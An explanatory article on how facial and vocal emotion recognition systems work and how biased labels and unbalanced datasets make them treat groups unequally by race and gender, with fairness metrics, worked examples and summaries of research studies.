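# Bias in affect recognition: how systems that read emotion from faces and voices treat groups unequally

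## What affect recognition systems do and how their bias is measured

Call centre staff at the insurer MetLife have used a program called Cogito during calls. It analyses the sound of the conversation in real time and displays prompts telling the employee to show more empathy, put more energy into their voice, slow down or answer faster. Conor Sprouls, a disability insurance representative, used it on 30 to 50 calls a day, the magazine Entrepreneur reported, and managers could follow their staff's scores on a dashboard. Cogito also analyses the customer's voice. MIT News, summarising an article in Wired, describes MetLife as using the program to detect distress and other emotions in callers.

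Affect recognition systems are software that assigns emotions or moods to a person from the face, the voice or other signals. Cogito is one example. The technology is also called emotion recognition or emotion AI. The University of Michigan School of Information traces it to affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s. Bias here means a systematic difference in how such a system scores groups of people. For example, a system might report anger more readily in the faces of one ethnic group, or miss distress more often in women's voices.

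Whether a score is correct depends on whether it should match perceived emotion, which is what observers think a person feels, or felt emotion. *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a prototype the office-rental company WeWork once had for tracking moods in its co-working spaces, in which an uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high score. A passer-by might have made the same mistake, and the software would then have agreed with the observer but been wrong about the worker. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to set the scope of its survey. It reserves "facial expression recognition" for reading what a face displays and "facial affect recognition" for inferring the state behind it, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. The major datasets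 fall under expression recognition because annotators labelled them by looking at faces, so a system trained on them learns perceived emotion. High average agreement with observers does not show how a system's errors are distributed, since it may be right about nine people in ten and make nearly all of its mistakes on one group.

### From a face to a score

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free research toolkit that follows the usual steps. A face detector first draws a box around each face it finds in the image and attaches a confidence to it. A face that the detector misses gets no score, which is one way a system can fail some people more than others. The toolkit then aligns each detected face to a standard position. Next, a module locates landmarks, which are fixed points around parts of the face such as the eyes and mouth. Its training datasets mark 68 or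 98 landmarks per face. For each landmark, the module computes a heatmap, in effect a probability for every position in the image, and averages over it to get the landmark's coordinates.

Coordinates record little more than where the parts of the face are, so a second network turns the whole aligned face into a long list of numbers called features. No single feature has an obvious meaning. OpenFace joins the coordinates to the features and passes the result to separate output modules for gaze, action units and emotion.

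An action unit is a coded facial muscle movement, such as a raised lip corner, described without naming an emotion. The scheme comes from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. Some systems detect these movements first and infer the emotion from them. OpenFace 3.0 instead uses a single layer to predict one of eight emotions directly from a shared representation, and it outputs the action units alongside. A person who sees "angry" next to a list of action units therefore cannot treat the list as the reason for the label.

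Hu and colleagues took their feature network from face recognition, where it had been trained to tell individuals apart. The features it learned probably carry information about age, sex and ethnicity, which the emotion layer can use.

The emotion layer learns from labels, which are the emotions that someone, usually a human rater, has attached to the training examples. The training set here is AffectNet, a collection of about a million face images. During training, the software compares its output with the labels and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the mismatch. Georgiou and colleagues note that neutral and happy faces dominate most public datasets, so Hu and colleagues gave errors on the rarer emotions more weight. The trained classifier produces a score for every emotion on its list. It can report the emotion with the highest score, or the operator can set a threshold and act only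 on scores above it. A lower threshold for anger catches more angry faces but also misreads more calm ones as angry.

### From a voice to a score

Voice systems follow the same plan but work from recorded speech. The older ones start from pitch, loudness and timing, which any listener would recognise. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*. Software measures pitch, energy and a compact summary of the sound spectrum over the course of a recording and condenses the measurements into statistics, which a conventional classifier maps to an emotion. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists speech rate as another widely used cue, and Cogito tracks interruptions and rapid speech. According to Peng and colleagues, nobody has found a set of acoustic measurements that reliably separates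 emotions, because speech varies so much between speakers, sentences and speaking rates.

In newer systems, a network learns its own description of the sound. Models such as HuBERT and WavLM first learn a general representation of speech from large amounts of audio without emotion labels. Developers then train an emotion classifier on top, which helps because labelled recordings are scarce. Some systems also analyze the words spoken. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) combines speech models with language models that work on the transcript, and tests them on MELD, a collection of dialogue from the sitcom Friends. The average utterance in MELD lasts 3.59 seconds, which gives a system little speech from which to judge emotion.

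Words can influence the score even when a system receives no transcript, because its learned representations of speech also encode the words. To test this, Peng and colleagues had a language model invent situations in which words and tone disagree, such as having to wish a happy birthday to someone the speaker dislikes, and had a speech synthesiser perform the lines. Twelve human experts discarded the clips in which the intended tone did not come through. Leading systems did far worse on the remaining 378 clips than on ordinary speech, and the researchers attribute part of the failure to models following the literal meaning. A product marketed as reading tone of voice may therefore rely partly on words. The clips are synthetic and total about twenty minutes, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real calls.

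Speech poses a further difficulty for treating groups equally. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) stress that a voice carries words, identity, accent and emotion in a single signal. An editor can delete a gendered word from a text, and can often mask part of a photograph, but has no comparable way to remove the accent from a recording and leave the rest intact. Withholding the speaker's sex or ethnicity from the model doesn't help much either, because accent, speech melody and voice quality often reveal it.

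### Named emotions, scales and general-purpose models

Most systems pick from a short list of named emotions, typically happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, often with neutral and sometimes with contempt. Others rate the person on two scales, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is). Contentment, for example, is pleasant with low arousal. With scales, the system doesn't have to force a faint or mixed expression into a category, but some distinctions are lost. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, which is one reason to add a third scale, dominance, as *E³mo-Bench* (2026) does. A scale also has no built-in point at which a person counts as angry, so anyone who wants to act on the score has to choose one.

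Affect recognition once required specialised software, but general multimodal models, the kind behind chatbots that accept images and sound as well as text, can now do it on request. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 20 such models 11,072 face images from four standard datasets and asked each model to choose from a list of emotions. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the dataset's label 61.55% of the time, compared with 12.5% to 14.3% for random guessing. It matched about 82% of the happy labels and 9% of the contemptuous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched 23% overall, largely because it chose "neutral" when an image was blurry.

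Newer models have replaced these, and low scores can also result from how the test is designed. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examines a benchmark of 2,500 generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts on 40 emotions. The benchmark's makers had concluded that the models did not reliably beat random guessing, but one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face. With a prompt that did not require this, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an agreement of 0.15 with the experts, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of experts reached 0.20 with each other. The paper also reports model agreement above the expert level, though the experts agreed little with each other.

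### Main uses

Call centres are an established market. Employers can now monitor the tone and pitch of conversations with customers, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), and *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls* (Gangopadhyay and a co-author, 2026) proposes a system that flags negative emotion at each turn of a live call. In hiring, the start-up Imentiv AI offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, The Irish Times reports. Such tools appeal partly because they promise something firmer than an interviewer's gut feeling. A manager at Airtame, a screen-sharing company of about 100 employees, wanted to add "a tangible aspect to hiring", according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. The app MorphCast analyses the emotions of people in meetings, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace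 surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. Outside the office, Georgiou and colleagues list classroom systems that estimate attention, confusion and frustration, vehicle systems that look for fatigue, distraction and road rage, and clinical tools that help to assess pain, depression and autism. Cogito's makers also built a phone app that looks for behaviour associated with post-traumatic stress, MIT News reported. Police and security services are another market, for surveillance and lie detection, and the Institute for the Future of Work warns of software that tags a protester as "agitated".

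More than half of large US employers use emotion AI on their staff, according to the University of Michigan School of Information (2024), but this figure includes systems that analyze written text or computer use as well as those that analyze faces or voices.

### Measuring unequal treatment

An audit tests a finished system from the outside by comparing its outputs across groups. The auditor needs faces or recordings from each group, usually with labels, and a statistic to compare. Overall accuracy is a common but poor choice because it treats missing a caller's anger and labeling a calm caller angry as the same mistake, even though only the calm caller is held responsible for an emotion that observers did not see.

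Researchers therefore analyze one emotion at a time and separate the errors by type. For anger, let Z = 1 when an example is labeled angry, Ẑ = 1 when the system classifies it as angry, and G be the person's group.

- The **true positive rate gap** is the difference between groups in P(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1, G), or how often the system recognises anger when the label says it is present.
- The **false positive rate gap** is the difference in P(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 0, G), or how often the system reports anger when the label says it is absent.
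- The **demographic parity gap** is the difference in P(Ẑ = 1 | G), or how often the system assigns anger at all, whatever the labels say.

Lin and colleagues use the usual names for three fairness criteria. A system satisfies equal opportunity when its true positive rate is the same across groups, equalized odds when its false positive rate is also the same, and demographic parity when its rate of positive predictions is the same.

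A small invented case shows why the separation matters. An auditor shows a system 100 neutral and 100 angry faces from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral faces called angry, of 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Angry faces recognised, of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Correct answers, of 200 | 175 | 175 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Faces called angry, of 200 | 85 (42.5%) | 105 (52.5%) |

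Accuracy is the same for both groups, but false reports of anger are three times as common in group B. Each of the three gaps is 10 percentage points. The true positive rate alone would also mislead, because it makes group B look better served. The system reports anger more readily in group B, as if it applied a lower threshold there, and this produces both the extra correct detections and the extra false alarms.

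The equal accuracy also depends on the test set being half angry and half calm. Most people on most calls are not angry. Suppose that each group has 2,000 people, of whom 100 are angry, and the rates stay the same. The system now labels 95 calm people as angry in group A and 285 in group B. Its accuracy is 94.25% for group A and 85.25% for group B. Of the people it labels as angry, 54% in group A and 76% in group B are calm.

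In general, the gaps cannot all be zero at once. If TPR and FPR are a group's true and false positive rates, and p is the share of the group whose label is anger, the system reports anger in a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of that group. If groups A and B have the same TPR and the same FPR, the difference between their shares is (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B). That is zero only if anger is equally common in both groups' labels, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the output is independent of the label. For example, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% for both groups, and anger in 50% of group A's labels but 30% of group B's, the system reports anger in 42.5% of group A and 27.5% of group B. It satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of 15 percentage points.

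Lin and colleagues conclude that practitioners have to choose which constraint to prioritize and justify that choice by the application. When a score can count against someone, as an anger score does in a job interview, the gap in false positive rates matters most. When a score brings help, as in pain assessment, the gap in true positive rates matters more, because people the system misses don't get that help.

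All of these measures rely on true labels to identify errors. An auditor can compute the demographic parity gap without labels, but to call that gap an error, the auditor has to know how often each group was really angry, which usually comes from the labels. Under the condition Lin and colleagues give for the labels, each label should be equally likely in every group given the same underlying state. Human raters may not meet this condition. If they see anger in group B's calm faces more often than in group A's, a model that copies their labels exactly will still have true positive and false positive rate gaps of zero.

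## How human stereotypes enter through emotion labels

Most emotion labels record a stranger's judgment. A rater, who usually knows nothing about the person or the occasion, looks at a photograph or listens to a few seconds of speech, then picks an emotion from a list or rates the person on a scale such as valence. Raters often disagree, so dataset makers may collect several judgments of each example and combine them, typically by majority vote for named emotions and by averaging for scales.

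Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, compared five widely used face datasets, which were labelled in quite different ways and by different people. About 40 crowdworkers labelled each image in RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the web. In AffectNet, which was used to train OpenFace 3.0, people labelled some 420,000 faces. A neural network trained on those labels then labelled another 540,000, with an accuracy of about 65%. For laboratory datasets such as the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF), the photographer asks a volunteer to pose an expression, so the label exists before the picture does, and experts often vet the pictures before release.

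Dataset makers also differ in how they settle disagreements. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected emotion labels for tweets. They counted an emotion as present if both annotators saw a slight trace or one saw it strongly, reasoning that one reader may catch a strong emotion that another misses.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Researchers have generally treated raters' personal biases as one more source of random noise, Chen and Joo write. A large pool of raters does cancel such noise, but only if the biases point in different directions. Suppose raters score anger on a scale, and rater i gives face j, from group g, the score

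r_ij = s_j + b_g + e_ij

Here s_j is the score an observer without expectations about groups would give, b_g is the bias all raters share when scoring members of group g, and e_ij is the rater's own error, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The mean over n independent raters is s_j + b_g plus an error with standard deviation σ/√n. With 40 raters, this standard deviation is about 16% of its value for a single rater, but b_g is unchanged.

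Majority voting reduces random error but can amplify a bias that raters share. If each rater has a 30% chance of misreading a calm face as angry, a panel of five gets the label wrong 16% of the time and a panel of 41 almost never does. In a hypothetical case of shared bias, raters see an ambiguous face in two versions that differ only in the person's apparent group. Each rater has a 45% chance of calling version A angry and a 55% chance of calling version B angry. A panel of five labels A angry 41% of the time and B 59% of the time. For a panel of 41, the figures are 26% and 74%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points in single judgments to 48 in the larger panel's labels, even though the larger panel looks more trustworthy. A dataset that stored the share of raters choosing each emotion would keep the gap at about 10 points.

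### How people read anger in Black and white faces

Much of the psychological research on whether raters share a bias concerns anger and race. In *Facing Prejudice*, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003) showed 24 European American students films of computer-generated faces that changed from hostile to happy over 16 seconds. Each face had a Black and a white version that differed only in skin tone and hair. The students pressed a key when they no longer saw the hostile expression. They also took an Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes by comparing how quickly a person sorts words when Black names share a response key with unpleasant words and when they share one with pleasant words.

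Students with higher implicit prejudice scores saw anger last longer on the Black faces (a standardized slope of 0.46). The scores had no detectable relation to timing on the white faces (0.09). The slow responses could have reflected indecision about Black faces, so a second study, also with 24 students, used faces that changed from neutral to hostile. Students with higher scores responded sooner to the Black faces (−0.42), which indecision cannot explain. Students' openly stated attitudes did not predict their timing in either study.

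These samples are small, and the result is a correlation. Some viewers saw more anger in Black faces than others did, but that doesn't establish the average bias of a whole pool of raters. In a companion finding from 2004, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen reported that people with more implicit prejudice were more likely to class racially ambiguous faces as Black when the faces looked angry. The nearest large test is *The Relation Between Evaluation and Racial Categorization of Emotional Faces*, in which Axt, Bar-Anan and Vianello repeated that work with more than 7,000 volunteers and replicated it in part. Indirect measures of racial attitude again predicted the tendency, though weakly, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.26. Self-reported attitudes predicted it too, which the original studies, with fewer than 60 participants each, had little chance of detecting. On average, volunteers in the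 first of the new studies classed happy faces as Black slightly more often than angry ones (60.5% against 59.05%), the reverse of the stereotype. Indirect and self-reported attitudes together explained between 3% and 8% of the variation between people, so screening raters for prejudice would probably remove only a little of the bias.

Studies of children's faces find a clearer average difference. In a preliminary study by Amy Halberstadt, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, prospective teachers rated the hostility of boys' overall behaviour from 1 to 5. NC State reported averages of 3.37 for Black boys and 2.12 for white boys, but Halberstadt cautioned that the result might not generalise. For *Racialized Emotion Recognition Accuracy and Anger Bias of Children's Faces* (2020), Halberstadt, Cooke and colleagues showed 178 prospective teachers 72 short clips of child actors displaying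 six emotions. The teachers were more likely to mistakenly see anger in Black children than in white children. NC State (2021) reported that Cooke and Halberstadt then found errors in the same direction in a further study of adults.

Results for adult faces are mixed. Li, Rawal and colleagues (2023), in *Masking our emotions*, had 116 adults identify the expressions of Black and white actors, with and without medical masks. Without masks, participants recognised anger in 83% of angry Black faces and 94% of angry white faces. They also mislabelled other expressions as anger less often for Black actors (159 times against 240), so both the true positive rate and the false positive rate for anger were lower for Black actors. Much of the difference in false positives came from faces posing disgust or fear. Participants mislabelled neutral faces as angry at similar rates, 3.3% for Black actors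 and 2.7% for white actors. Yet they rated Black actors' anger as more intense. A dataset of emotion labels and a dataset of intensity ratings could therefore have opposite biases even if the same people labelled both.

Li and colleagues point out that they used adult actors and unmistakable poses, whereas Halberstadt's team had used children and subtler expressions. Their photographs also show different people, who may have posed differently. Computer-generated faces avoid that problem but are somewhat less realistic.

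Racial bias in anger ratings also depends on how many faces people see at once. Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception*, blended neutral and angry photographs into faces with known anger levels from 1 to 50, and asked people to estimate the level. For single faces, participants overestimated Black people's anger more than white people's, by 0.57 points in an American sample and 1.70 in an Australian one. When they saw 12 faces at once, the difference reversed, by 1.71 and 1.86 points. A rater who labels one portrait at a time is closer to the single-face condition. A shift of one or two points on the 50-point scale will not change the label of a furious face, but it may change the label of a face near the boundary between neutral and angry.

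The raters' own background can change how their labels are biased. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit Racial Attitudes Influence Perceived Emotional Intensity on Other-Race Faces*, found that Chinese participants with a stronger implicit bias against white people saw more intense anger, fear and sadness in white faces. A company that moves its labelling to another country may therefore replace one bias with another. Matching raters to the faces they label may not solve the problem either. Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization on adults’ recognition*, tested South Asian and white Canadians on faces from both groups and found that neither group had a general advantage with its own, as both read the South Asian faces more accurately.

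Shared knowledge may matter more where the signal is cultural. Dorn and colleagues compared three African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English with nine annotators who did not speak the dialect. In tweets with many features of the dialect, the non-speakers saw more disgust than the speakers did, and their labels across emotions were more strongly correlated with profanity-related features. The choice of raters also affected which model outputs counted as errors. When the speakers' labels were the standard for dialect-heavy tweets, the text model SpanEmo falsely reported anger in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for tweets in general American English. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that three people cannot represent a community. Tweets also have no tone of voice, but some voice systems analyse transcripts as well as sound, so they could have the same problem.

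### The gender gap in "happy" and "angry" labels

The gender stereotype is that men are angry and women are happy. *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* reports that people tend to see angry faces as male, and that children already do so at five or six. It also cites a contrary result, in which viewers rated androgynous angry faces as angrier when they had a female hairline, perhaps because the anger was unexpected. Summerell and colleagues found in two of three experiments that people overestimated men's anger more than women's.

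Chen and Joo looked for the stereotype in the labels themselves. A simple count would not do, because women in web photographs may in fact smile more. They therefore compared men and women whose faces showed the same action units. In their definition, labels are unbiased if the label Y is independent of gender Z once the action units are known:

P(Y = 1 | AU, Z = male) = P(Y = 1 | AU, Z = female)

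For happiness, Chen and Joo used the two facial movements that conventionally define it, raised cheeks and raised lip corners. They checked every image for these movements with an earlier version of OpenFace, which they had first tested on 24,600 images marked by expert coders. It was right about raised lip corners 88.7% of the time for men and 88.5% for women, and its accuracy on raised cheeks was just as close between the two groups.

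They examined two laboratory datasets, KDEF and the Chicago Face Database, and three from the web, RAF-DB, AffectNet and ExpW. Of the faces that showed both movements, the table gives the share labeled "happy".

| Dataset | Men | Women | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7, not significant |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | +0.6, not significant |
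| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | +6.9 |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | +9.7 |
| AffectNet, labels by people (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | +8.2 |
| AffectNet, labels by a network (web) | 90.7% | 93.4% | +2.7 |

All the differences in the web-collected datasets are statistically significant. RAF-DB shows the gap even though about 40 people rated each image, as one would expect if the raters shared the same bias. The gap in AffectNet's human labels grew to 11.7 points for faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, a more ambiguous smile.

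Chen and Joo conclude that the laboratory labels are free of the bias, which they attribute to expert vetting. The evidence for this is weaker than for their finding about the web datasets. In the Chicago Face Database, 48.7% of women and 38.3% of men with the ambiguous smile were labeled "happy", a gap about as large as in the web datasets. The database has only 1,207 images, so the difference could be due to chance.

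The detector is another weak point, even though it is almost equally accurate for men and women. If OpenFace missed more real smiles in women and reported more nonexistent ones in men, unbiased labels would look biased. Recording each movement only as present or absent could also hide stronger smiles among women. Chen and Joo addressed the second possibility by repeating the analysis with the intensity of each movement, and gender still predicted the label in all the web data.

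For anger, the gap was reversed. Among faces with a lowered brow, AffectNet's human raters had labelled 28.7% of the men and 11.2% of the women angry. In RAF-DB, the figures were 29.5% and 6.1%. This evidence is weaker because Chen and Joo matched faces on one movement at a time, while their definition of anger involves four. The men with lowered brows may also have tightened their lips more often than the women. The detector's accuracy on lowered brows differed by gender until Chen and Joo adjusted it, and they had no expert codes to check it against for two of the other movements.

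Chen and Joo compared racial groups only on the "happy" label and found no systematic bias. Their sample of AffectNet's human labels had 2,833 Black faces and 23,780 white ones, and they ask for more balanced data. Their results therefore leave open whether anger labels differ by race, the question most of the psychological experiments address.

A further experiment links the labels to a model's output. Chen and Joo trained a classifier on ExpW's original labels and tested it on Chicago faces, where equal shares of the men and women were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. After they altered the training labels so that men and women with the same facial movements were equally often labeled "happy", the figures were 36.6% and 36.0%. Their proposed correction keeps the original labels and uses the action units to guide training.

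### Do facial movements reveal emotions?

Matching faces on action units makes the labels comparable between groups, but it does not establish that a person with raised cheeks and lip corners feels happy. Psychologists disagree about how much faces reveal feelings. Basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman did most to establish, holds that each of a small set of emotions has a characteristic expression that people everywhere share.

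Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers drew on more than 1,000 studies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) to assess how reliably people make the expected facial movement when they feel an emotion, and how specific the movement is to that emotion. They found that, on average, adults scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are not angry, for instance when they concentrate. The researchers also noted that observers agree more when they choose from a short list of emotion words than when they name the emotion freely. Many dataset makers use such lists, so agreement among their raters may overstate how clearly the faces show emotion.

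A low rate of scowling doesn't by itself refute Ekman's theory. Ekman had long argued that people learn display rules, social norms about when to hide or exaggerate an expression. An angry employee facing a customer, for example, may suppress a scowl. In *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About* (2016), Ekman also reported that about 80% of the emotion researchers who answered a survey saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. The survey came before the review and doesn't contradict its figures, because an expression can be universal and still appear in a minority of angry moments.

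Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied more directly in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), arguing that Barrett's team had tested too crude a theory. They said that people express dozens of emotions through the face, body and voice together, often in blends, and that testing six stock expressions therefore cannot show how much expressions reveal. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyze six million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen kinds of expression were associated with particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and 70% of the pattern of associations held across 12 world regions.

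That is good evidence that expressions vary systematically with what people are doing, but it does not measure what they felt, because the networks learned the expressions from human raters' labels. Cowen and Keltner's argument depends on distinguishing many emotions and on using cues beyond the face, so it gives little support to a product that assigns one of six emotions to a single frame.

### Why poor validity leaves room for bias

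Poor validity and group bias are separate faults. Software that reported anger at random in one face out of ten would reveal nothing about anyone's feelings, but it would show no gap between groups in true positive rate, false positive rate or demographic parity. Other software might detect people's anger well overall and still label calm people angry twice as often in one group as in another.

Poor validity does make group bias easier, because a rater who gets little information from a face has to lean on expectations. Suppose that a rater believes 10% of people in group A and 20% in group B are angry at any moment. Suppose also that people scowl 30% of the time when angry, the upper end of the review's figure, and 5% of the time otherwise. The remaining numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the rater who sees a scowl should put the probability of anger at

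(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 40%

for group A. The same calculation gives 60% for group B. A rater who picks the likelier answer will label the same scowl "not angry" in one group and "angry" in the other. If people scowled 90% of the time when angry and 1% otherwise, the probabilities would be 91% and 96%, and both faces would get the same label.

Even if the rater's belief about group B were true and the probabilities were correct on average, calm people in group B who scowled would still be wrongly labeled angry, while calm people in group A who scowled would not. Asking people what they felt would make the labels more reliable, although groups may differ in how readily they admit to anger. Raters usually cannot ask the people in photographs collected from the web.

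## How unbalanced training data becomes a larger bias in the model

A dataset can link a group with an emotion because its raters are biased or because of which photographs it includes. If the men in a collection of web images scowl more often than the women, accurate raters will label the men angry more often. A model trained on those labels can then learn to treat being male as a sign of anger.

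Training data can include some groups much less often than others (representational bias) or show some groups disproportionately with certain emotions (stereotypical bias). The face dataset AffectNet has both. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) sorted 282,853 of AffectNet's training images by label, gender and race. AffectNet does not record who the people are, so they estimated apparent gender and race with FairFace, a classifier that makes some mistakes, especially about race.

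The first table shows representational bias.

| Apparent race | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 192,528 | 68.1% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 25,570 | 9.0% |
| Black | 20,506 | 7.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 18,444 | 6.5% |
| East Asian | 16,464 | 5.8% |
| Indian | 5,337 | 1.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 4,004 | 1.4% |

The second shows stereotypical bias in the same images.

| Label | Women | Men | Men's share |
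|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 71.9% |
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 40.5% |
| All seven labels | 142,931 | 139,922 | 49.5% |

Women and men appear in almost equal numbers, but 12.7% of the men and only 4.9% of the women are labelled "angry". White faces outnumber Black faces by more than nine to one, yet 8.8% of each group is labelled angry. Across all racial groups, the share ranges from 4.1% for East Asian faces to 11.2% for Middle Eastern faces. The equal shares for Black and white faces do not rule out bias among the raters. If the Black people in these photographs scowled less often than the white people, raters who overstated Black people's anger could still have produced equal shares.

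### Measuring the imbalance in a dataset

In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) compared 17 measures of imbalance. Several come from ecology, where biologists use them to measure species diversity. Many of the 17 ranked datasets in nearly the same order, so the researchers recommend only a few.

One suggested measure of representational bias is the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ p_g ln p_g), where p_g is group g's share of the dataset. Seven equal-sized groups would score 7, and a single group would score 1. AffectNet's race counts give about 3.2. The Shannon evenness index measures how equal in size the groups are, regardless of how many there are.

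For stereotypical bias they suggest Cramér's V, which summarises the association between group and emotion across the whole dataset on a scale from 0 to 1. AffectNet's gender counts give about 0.19, which counts as a medium association by the usual convention. To find out which combinations are responsible, they recommend Ducher's Z. When a group and an emotion occur together more often than chance would predict,

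Z = (observed count − expected count) / (largest possible count − expected count)

For angry men in AffectNet, the expected count is the number of angry faces times the share of men in the dataset, or about 12,251. The observed count is 17,803. If every angry face were a man's, the count would be 24,765, the largest possible. Z is the observed excess over the expected count divided by the largest possible excess, or 5,552 / 12,514 = 0.44, so the dataset is 44% of the way from no association to the strongest one possible. For happy women, Z is 0.18. When a combination is rarer than expected, a matching formula gives negative values down to −1.

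The researchers applied these measures to 20 facial expression datasets. The 11 made in laboratories had the most representational bias, since they rely on a few volunteers. KDEF, for example, contains a single racial group by FairFace's estimate. Most of the laboratory datasets had almost no stereotypical bias, because each volunteer posed every emotion. The seven datasets collected through internet searches had more varied faces but more stereotypical bias, especially by gender. The two drawn from films and television had intermediate representational bias and differed widely in stereotypical bias. A developer who switches from laboratory to web images to get more diverse faces may therefore end up with data that links gender and emotion more strongly.

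No dataset was free of bias. ExpW was one of the best overall, but it has far fewer East Asian and Indian faces labelled angry than expected (Z ≤ −0.45 for both groups).

### Emotion and gender in web-scale data and synthetic faces

General-purpose models learn mainly from captioned web images, not from faces that raters have labelled. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) looked for the same associations in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images used to train image generators. They retrieved 464,161 images from a sample of about a million web addresses and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Men were linked to anger (Z = 0.42) and women to happiness (Z = 0.19). The associations with race were subtle, and many depended on which of two classifiers was used to estimate race. With both classifiers, Latino or Hispanic faces appeared angry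 or sad less often than expected. None of the recurring patterns that the researchers list links Black faces to anger.

The researchers labelled these emotions with a model, Emo-AffectNet, instead of human annotators. The model was trained on a combination of emotion datasets and matches 66.4% of the labels in AffectNet's test set. Its results for LAION-5B are very close to the values of 0.44 and 0.18 from AffectNet's own counts. Photographs from across the web may share this pattern, or the model may have learned it from its training datasets and applied it to new faces. The 95% confidence interval for men and anger, 0.40 to 0.43, reflects only sampling error, so it does not help decide between these explanations. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ask for the results to be checked against human labels.

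Image generators produce associations of their own. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked four Western and four Chinese generators for photorealistic portraits of a person, naming either no emotion or one of six. They then used software to estimate the gender, race and age of each of the 56,000 faces.

When the prompt named no emotion, about 58% of the faces looked male. The share rose to about 74% for "sad", 73% for "fearful" and 80% for "surprised", and it also rose for "angry" and "disgusted". Anger also made the faces older, raising the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. Disgust raised the share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. Happiness changed the demographic mix least.

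These results don't match human stereotypes, which associate sadness and fear with women. Wei and colleagues suggest that the generators have learned a cruder rule that links unpleasant emotions in general to older, white, male faces. The audit did not trace the rule to particular training images, and the makers of the Chinese models have not opened their data to comparable scrutiny. A developer who used such portraits to train an affect recognition system would start with a dataset that already contains this bias.

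The direction of the shift also depends on how the generator gets its instructions. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave photographs to a model that described each person's emotion in words, then passed the descriptions to an image generator. The generated faces tended to look younger and more often female than the originals. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, so the generator had to supply it. The researchers also found that the describing model sometimes relied on hair or background when choosing an emotion.

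### Which imbalance carries over into the model

An unbalanced dataset does not always produce an unequal model. In a supplement to their 2023 study, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues made versions of AffectNet with different proportions of women, keeping the total size and the number of images per emotion the same. They trained a standard image network on each version and measured true positive rates separately for women and men.

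Removing all women from the dataset had surprisingly little effect. Most true positive rates changed by no more than 10%, though recognition of women's anger was affected more. But when women were removed only from the happy images, the network recognised fewer than 40% of happy women, compared with more than 85% when the imbalance was less extreme. Both datasets had the same happy images, all of men. With no women in the training data, the network could apply what it had learned from men. When it saw thousands of women, none of them happy, it could learn that a woman's face was evidence against happiness.

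Imbalance affected the recognition of anger more than that of happiness. With balanced data, the network recognised about 40% of angry faces of either gender. When all the angry training images showed one gender, that figure rose to about 60% for that gender and fell to about 10% for the other. For happiness, accuracy fell mostly at the extremes, but for anger the rates changed steadily as the proportions moved away from balance. A smile is easy to recognise, so the network can rely less on other clues.

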